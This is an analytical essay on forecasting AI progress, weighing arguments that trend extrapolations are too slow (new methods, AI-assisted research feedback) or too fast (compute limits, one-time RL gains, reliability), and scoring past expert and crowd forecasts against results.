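Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, while a much more careful report by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges Cotra's forecast to be about twenty years too late. He is comparing it with current forecasts, since human-level AI has not arrived. But Cotra was clearly wrong about one input. She assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors,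 she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that is growth by a factor of about 1.5 million instead of about 2,200.

Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. So although she reasoned from the brain, her forecast still depended on a trend that she had measured badly. Comparing AI with the brain gives a good reason not to rule out human-level AI in the near future, but it is a poor way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

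### Training methods missing from the old data

Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly by training larger ones on more text. Scores in mathematics rose steeply after they added another training stage to produce reasoning models. In this stage, the model works through problems with checkable answers in long chains of steps, and training reinforces the chains that end in a correct answer. The finished model can then use more computation on harder questions.

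Erdil expects many such breaks over the next decade. He argues that a trend reflects only the methods developers have already used, and that they will keep finding new ones. Since they drop the methods that don't work, a new method can raise the trend but will rarely lower it. If so, forecasts that extrapolate the trend will tend to be too low.

However, past data also include the effects of earlier inventions. If new methods arrive regularly, the fitted slope already includes their average contribution, and a forecaster who adds extra progress for future inventions counts them twice. The slope also reflects developers dropping failed methods, because they did that in the past too.

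The argument depends on how regularly major new methods arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of AI ability rises by 10 points a year, and that a major new method adds another 10 points once every five years. The long-run average is 12 points a year. A forecaster who fits a line to four years without a new method will predict 10 a year, which is too low, while one who fits a line to two years that include a new method will predict 15, which is too high. If the same gains came from dozens of small improvements every year, both forecasters would predict about 12.

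Alexander counts only two "kinks" in the history of AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Two are far too few to estimate how often kinks happen. They also don't support the idea that the pace since 2024 will continue, because a line fitted to those years may include a one-off gain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has a different reason to expect forecasts like Cotra's to be too slow. Existing methods may work quickly and produce human-level AI early. If they don't, researchers will have decades to look for something better, and will probably find it. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up, though because existing methods have worked quickly, not because researchers found a new paradigm. The argument applies mainly to forecasts that look decades ahead. When forecasting next year's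 models, the possibility of a new method is a reason to raise the top of the range, but hardly a reason to change the central estimate.

### AI that helps to build AI

The third argument is that AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, and better systems can do more of it. The rate of progress therefore depends on how capable AI already is, and a forecast based on years when AI hardly helped will be too slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. In 2021 its staff wrote all the code themselves. Later they copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 coding agents could write and edit entire files.

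A simple equation expresses the idea:

C(next) = C + g × s(C)

C is capability on an index such as the ECI, g is the progress people would make in one period without AI's help, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that progress. If s always equals 1, progress is constant. The table uses invented numbers in which g is 10 points, s is 1 + C/100, and the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles with every 10 points.

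| Period | Horizon at a constant rate | Speed-up from AI | Horizon with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.00 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1.10 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 1.21 | 4.3 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 1.33 | 9.9 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 1.46 | 25 hours |
| 6 | 64 hours | 1.77 | 210 hours |
| 8 | 256 hours | 2.14 | 2,770 hours |

The two columns are close for three periods, but by the eighth they differ by a factor of almost eleven, although AI has little more than doubled the speed of research.

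This version overstates how much progress would accelerate because it leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further step takes more work. If each 10-point gain made the next one 20% harder but AI sped up research by only 10%, progress would slow down. With a fixed number of staff and chips, progress accelerates only if AI's speed-up of research grows faster than the difficulty.

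Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that one can compare with data. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles A. Progress in A sustains its own acceleration if

a + b × c > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of A on the pace of further improvements in A is a, the effect of AI capabilities on that pace is b, and the effect of A on capabilities is c. In most industries a is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The question is whether the loop through AI, b × c, is large enough to close the gap.

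By their rough estimate, each ECI point must raise research effort by roughly 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. In the past, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency. Those 6.5 points must therefore also multiply research effort by about 2.7.

The best available figure is lower, at 9% per point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. By then, Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. The 9% assumes that the productivity gain was spread evenly over those points. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not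 yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a gain in engineering produces a smaller gain in research, because research also needs chips and experiments. Both corrections would weaken the feedback. But the 9% is an average. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, in a research note from METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

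Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sceptical. In this model, growth sustains itself only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and also does more work per chip quickly enough. If it takes over too few tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If it doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The returns to taking over tasks and to efficiency must both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 and 1.07 respectively, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Growth became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become so if recent rates of improvement continued, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

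### Scarce chips and low-hanging fruit

Tadepalli's simulations don't account for one of the main objections, that researchers need computing power for experiments. A thousand tireless AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In their main model, thinking easily replaced compute. When they allowed for the need to run experiments on the scale of the largest models, it hardly did. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often small experiments are enough.

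The other objection is that AI may use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% speedup had taken about 16 hours of human work, worth $2,500. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing gains for longer. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and one heavily worked contest may not be typical of AI research.

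AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. The gain can never exceed a factor of two unless the other process improves too. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

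*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent a self-sustaining acceleration once AI did all of the research, though the data are limited. It finds mixed evidence on whether limits on compute would prevent one.

But forecasts based on past trends can be too slow even if the feedback never sustains itself. The condition for self-sustaining feedback assumes that staff and computing power stay fixed, and so far both have been growing quickly. Suppose research gets 20% harder each period and growing budgets exactly offset this, so progress is steady. If AI then adds another 5% to research effort each period, progress will accelerate for as long as budgets keep growing, even though 5% alone could never offset the rising difficulty. The "too slow" view needs only this weaker kind of feedback,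 provided that budgets and computing power keep growing.

Another limit is how long each cycle of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI improves in steps, and that some steps, such as designing a better way to train a model, take months. AI could shorten these steps, but they would probably still take some time. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while and then settle at a faster but constant rate. Forecasts that kept using the old trend would then fall further behind every year.

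### Why an early acceleration looks like a steady trend

If feedback is making growth faster than exponential, the results should eventually show it, but a few points are not enough. The first five readings in the table's feedback column rise from 1 hour to 25 hours, and an ordinary exponential that multiplies by 2.23 each period passes within about 8% of all five. That gap is smaller than the corrections of up to 20% that METR has made to some of its own time horizons. A forecaster would reasonably choose the exponential because it is simpler. For the eighth period, it would predict about 570 hours, while the true figure would be 2,770.

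Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, for a total of 71.6%. A measure that grew by 20% every month would grow by 72.8% over the three months. Only the readings in between distinguish the two, and an error of a few percentage points in those would hide the difference. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because two or three strong models in a row can make a steady trend look like it is accelerating.

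More data would help, but Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because what happens later depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. The same progress can also be accurately described as linear or exponential, depending on the units. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

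A particular weakness of time horizons is that they can accelerate sharply even when reliability improves at a steady rate. Ord compares them to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a machine's chance of failing in any hour falls one percentage point at a time, from 4% to 1%, the average time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100. A time horizon could likewise grow faster than exponentially, without any feedback, because models were approaching perfect reliability on one kind of task.

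Direct evidence on AI's contribution to research would therefore be more useful than another data point on the trend. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They also want randomised trials of how much each gain in capability adds to researchers' productivity.

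## The case that past trends make forecasts too fast

Some forecasters expect AI progress to fall behind its past trend. They argue that progress has depended on growth in spending, chips and staff that cannot continue, and that part of its recent speed came from a one-time gain.

### Inputs that cannot keep growing

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that spending kept tripling each year, OpenAI alone would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029. OpenAI already plans slightly slower growth. It forecasts that its data centres will draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year.

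Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that growth in compute would probably slow some time between 2028 and 2032. He thought that large technology companies could afford training runs costing about $10 billion by 2028. A further tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than those companies earned in a year. At the rate chips were then selling, AI would use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. But Todd gives roughly even odds that AI will by then be good enough at research, or profitable enough, to get past these limits.

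Larger investments also take longer to turn into working computers. A company can rent thousands of AI chips within days and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess of about one extra year of waiting for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors will want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next, so the waits add up. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

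The size of this delay is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that scale typically takes two years. The waits also hadn't slowed OpenAI's spending by 2026, if Brockman's figure is right.

How much a slowdown in compute would delay AI depends on how closely the two are linked. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work through the case in which time horizons and compute grow in proportion, which Becker also defends in his talk:

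future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under it, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

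Whitfill and colleagues tested the link by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training recipe. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one common slope explained about 91% of the variation. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained the large Llama models on the same amount of text as the small ones. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer still.

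However, their model leaves out any speed-up from AI that does AI research, so its forecast of 2033 assumes no such speed-up.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The next stretch of scaling as large as the one since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years instead of about six. The forecast assumes that AI doesn't become a "transformative commercial success" by about 2029, according to a summary by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular).

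The argument that growth in inputs will slow depends on how much more users will pay for a more capable model. Suppose a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much to its users. If each doubling of task length requires more than twice as much compute, developers eventually run out of customers willing to pay for the next one. But a worker who can be left alone for a month may be worth far more than thirty who each need new instructions every day. If the same is true of models, revenue could keep up with costs for longer. Nobody has good data on how the value of a model rises with its abilities.

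In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) uses the American space programme as an example of spending growth that did not last. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget when it began in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected that trend to lead to a base on the moon. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. The moon landings earned no money, though, while AI companies already have large revenues.

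### A bargain in reinforcement learning

Since 2024, METR's time horizons have doubled about twice as fast as before. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning (training by reward), the stage that turned language models into reasoning models. Developers had used very little compute on this stage, so they could multiply it many times with little effect on the total cost.

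In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the gains from reinforcement learning using slopes he read off charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. Letting a finished model think 100 times longer typically raises its score on a hard test from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times as much of it. This inefficiency didn't matter as long as reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training.

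Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on pre-training, the earlier training stage, and 0.01 units on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1, or by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and the one after that raises it to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. From then on, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal spending on the two stages by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much, so after one or two more tenfold steps he saw "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

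The slopes come from very few charts. Most of these cover one company's models and one mathematics contest, and OpenAI had removed the absolute numbers from some of the charts. A better training method could also change the slope. But the arithmetic of growth from a small base doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it explains how a trend could be unusually steep for two years without anything new to keep it steep.

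If that is what happened, the fast stretch was a one-time gain spread over two years. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the doubling time for time horizons will lengthen from three and a half months to seven, with the slowdown starting in 2026 and complete in 2027. Models would keep the gains from two years at the faster rate, leaving time horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend and AI roughly two years ahead of it.

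In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord's main prediction was "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected only a little slowing in 2026 because reinforcement learning still had room to grow and a lot of new computing power was about to arrive. He also warned that time horizons might keep rising just because developers let models think for longer. METR's measure doesn't account for how much a success costs, so it could miss a slowdown that customers would notice in their bills.

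By October 2026 there was no clear sign of the predicted return to the slower pace. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, was still on the faster trend in February. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the LessWrong post uses as a cross-check, was rising in September at about the rate it has kept since 2024. METR's plot can't settle the question because it ends in May with Claude Mythos, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon, the slower rate would lead to about 32 hours by December and the faster rate to about 87, but METR has few tasks anywhere near that long.

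However, readers who commented on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that on the chart of 80% horizons, the models after o3 seem to have returned to the earlier, slower slope, with Opus 4.6 on the same line. One of them added that some METR staff suspected that the recent 50% figures were too high. These remarks concern only a handful of data points, but a slowdown in reliable performance is what one would expect if the bargain were ending. The forecast was for the slower pace to return fully in 2027, so it has not failed yet.

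### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that runs out of something it needs usually follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then levels off. The standard formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the midpoint, the date at which the curve stands at half its ceiling and starts to flatten. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter and the formula becomes

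y ≈ L × e^(−km) × e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint affect it only through the product L × e^(−km), so a much higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same early data. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Period | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
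| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

Up to period 4, even the curve with the lowest ceiling is at most about 13% below the exponential. The ceiling becomes visible only when growth is already slowing.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed, whereas METR had concluded from a similar exercise that any midpoint lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared errors in minutes, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determined it.

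Later results don't fit this curve. At its midpoint, in June 2025, the curve is at half its ceiling. The best model METR had measured by then was o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be around four hours. Opus 4.6 reached about three times that in the month the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens. Past growth would therefore look steadily exponential if each new method arrived as gains from the previous one slowed, but that growth doesn't guarantee that another method will follow.

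This model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Both curves were therefore already well below Opus 4.6 in February. Ge and colleagues say they don't mean it as a rigorous forecast and that data alone can't rule out either curve. Their argument holds up better than their dates, because whether growth continues depends on whether developers find something as productive as reasoning was, and a curve fitted to past results can't predict that.

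### The price of another nine

Even if time horizons keep growing, it may take a long time before people can rely on AI for important work. Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision work on Tesla's driver-assistance system, describes improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and reaching 99.9% takes as much again. The table shows the chance of completing a 50-step job at each level of reliability, if every step must succeed and the steps fail independently.

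| Success per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

At 99% reliability per step, a model finishes a 50-step job about three times in five, which is enough for a demonstration but not for regular work. Reliability has to reach 99.9% per step before the failure rate falls to about one job in twenty, and a business running a thousand such jobs a day would still have about 49 failures to find and repair each day.

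In the last column, each nine makes the feasible job ten times longer, which complicates the argument. If every nine takes the same amount of work and developers work at a steady pace, the 50% horizon will grow exponentially, as METR has found. Karpathy's rule therefore gives reason to expect a long wait between impressive and dependable performance, but not a slowdown in the trend.

If a model fails at a constant rate as it works and has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. To succeed as often on eight-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours. That is five and a half doublings away, which would take 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or a little over three years if it doubles every seven. A model that can notice and fix its own mistakes would reach that reliability sooner.

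Developers may also need to learn about failures from real use. In the published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI agents would often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes cost money and people are reluctant to be test subjects. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Ajeya Cotra replied that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. Narayanan agreed that strong evidence of this would count against his view.

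### Self-driving cars and a receding goal

Self-driving cars are the usual example of how long the last gains in reliability can take. In 2007 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless cars through mock city streets, and several finished. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company meant to supply the software.

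*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, points out that these forecasts failed despite astounding progress. By then, cars from Waymo and Cruise had travelled millions of miles without a driver, but each solved problem had exposed another. Developers can't find out how a car handles blowing rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it has to handle rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter a fire engine. Few people foresaw that pranksters would disable the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a car would drive into wet concrete.

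General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, but by 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. The optimists were right that the technology would work, though wrong about the date and about most of the companies. No one yet sells a private car that can drive itself anywhere in any weather.

The essay argues that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Researchers once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess well. Then they built strong chess programs that searched through moves, and learned that chess didn't require general intelligence. Forecasters who use the latest success to judge the distance to human-level AI will therefore tend to underestimate that distance, because they don't yet know what else human-level AI requires.

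This is a reason to doubt forecasts of when AI will match people at everything, but it has little bearing on forecasts of a measure with a fixed definition, such as the time horizon. Some of the essay's evidence is also dated. According to the essay, AI was succeeding only at tasks that needed no background knowledge and that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, without going back to revise. Opus 4.6 completes about half of METR's software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Those tasks still come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, though, so the point about background knowledge has held up better than the point about length.

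Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, applies a similar distinction to AI research in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He fully expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He also thinks it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate research on pre-training, at least the choice of architecture and data, in two to three years. Such work suits AI because a program can check the results, for example by measuring how many words a chip processes per second.

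But Lambert thinks this will make experiments easier and models much cheaper without making them dramatically different in nature. When leading researchers say AI will soon be better than them at their jobs, he suspects they are generalising from engineering, where they see a massive acceleration. As engineering stops being the bottleneck, good ideas will matter more. He doesn't expect economically valuable superhuman abilities to follow automatically outside mathematics and programming.

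Under Lambert's forecast, measures of programming and efficiency could stay on trend or even beat it, but anyone who read them as progress towards superintelligence in every field would be disappointed. His view depends on research ideas being harder to automate than engineering.

### Walls that failed to appear

People who expect AI to slow down have often been wrong about what would slow it. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, says he made this mistake himself. Around 2021, he was fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In 2024, many people thought language models had plateaued with GPT-4, shortly before reasoning models arrived.

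Carlini lists other supposed limits that researchers have at least partly overcome. One was that a model could never do better than its training data, but models trained on the chess games of weak players have learned to play better than any of those players. Another was that a model could think only a fixed number of steps ahead, but models can now write out their reasoning and continue from there. He argues that nobody knows of a law that limits language models in the way that physics prevents a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, and he asks sceptics to name in advance a specific achievement that would change their minds.

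This record should make people distrust claims that AI will never do some particular thing. It is weaker evidence that no limit exists, since progress can pass many predicted limits before reaching a real one. Carlini suspects that something fundamental will eventually stop the exponential growth, but says he has "no earthly idea" what it will be. Most of the failed predictions were also about what language models can learn, whereas limits on money or electricity are easier to calculate in advance. Even if models keep surprising their critics, customers still have to pay for the next data centre.

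## Who was surprised: forecasts scored against what happened

Comparing results with forecasts written down beforehand is a harder test of a theory about AI progress than finding past results that fit it. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2016. They usually start from the median forecast, the value the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. They also check the range the forecaster gave. If someone states many 80% intervals, about 80% of the results should fall inside them.

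### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked scientists who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Alexander graded their answers in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the respondents' 90% intervals was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

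In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper found that these errors followed a pattern, with AI progressing faster than expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. For example, the researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could in 2023.

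Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same questions and mostly new respondents. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Three had happened before the survey began. For instance, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

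The nine-to-nil score is less damning than it looks, because Alexander graded the survey so soon. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. But early grading doesn't explain the eight extreme misses. If the researchers' ranges had been right, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

Alexander came to suspect that the 2016 survey had only looked accurate. He thinks respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and very hard ones about fifty. If they had chosen only this way, their forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas if they had been predicting fixed dates and had learned nothing new, the dates wouldn't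 have moved. The median change was three years. Wording also made a large difference in 2016. Researchers gave a median of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when Grace asked the same thing about every occupation.

A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* concluded that the researchers in the first survey had done well "by luck/coincidence", but Cotra and Piper call that survey reasonably well calibrated. The evidence seems to favour the doubters. In the second survey, the order in which researchers expected the milestones hardly matched the order in which AI reached them (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2), and it is hard to see why a similar group would have lost its skill in six years. But the grading is also rough, since Alexander counts two milestones, one of them transcribing speech as well as a human,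 as achieved when he scores the first survey and as not achieved when he scores the second.

### Contests on mathematics and exam questions

Benchmarks make forecasts easier to grade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each benchmark by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

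At the time, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Their forecasts were much closer on two vision tests. Systems scored 75.3% on recognizing actions in videos, slightly above the forecast of 73.0%, and 66.6% on recognizing images altered to fool them, slightly below the forecast of 70.4%.

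Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%. If the paper had appeared two days later, the official record would have shown the forecast as slightly too fast instead of too slow, though the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following months.

Low pay may also have hurt the forecasts, since the prizes came to about $20 per question for each participant. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from a group with a strong record, and Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of what that group expected for 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

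*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports much better results for the next round, in which Steinhardt also took part. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had expected slightly too much on MATH and too little on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did marginally better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that two existing models combined would already have scored 74.2%.

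Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had correctly expected larger models to produce most of the gains on MMLU, but in his forecast for MATH he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. A good record on two questions could easily be luck, so checking his reasoning adds evidence that the scores alone don't provide.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

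In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked for four months on questions about catastrophic risks (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute calls people with an outstanding forecasting record "superforecasters". Most of them had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). They had mostly shown their skill on geopolitical questions.

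Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The experts thought it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, but a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

The superforecasters seem to have done worse than the experts. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that any system would exceed 55% on MATH in 2024. Most of them submitted that forecast around July 2022, when Minerva had just scored 50%, and Steinhardt thinks they hadn't taken its result into account. The experts may have done better only because they had heard about Minerva in time. If so, the superforecasters were missing information rather than skill, but this will often happen to forecasters who don't follow a fast-moving field.

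Steinhardt ranks Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The comparison with XPT is indirect. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, and he was writing in 2023, so he compared its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Shortly after the June 2023 deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of his post disagreed about whether a result obtained with the equivalent of a calculator should count under the rules.

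Both XPT groups also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. The question is still open, but the forecast looks far too low, since OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A reader of Cotra and Piper's essay suspected groupthink, because the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Deferring to the superforecasters seems to have made the experts' forecast worse, though it is usually sensible to defer to people with excellent records.

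### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The group was therefore far from typical, and more likely than most to forecast too much progress.

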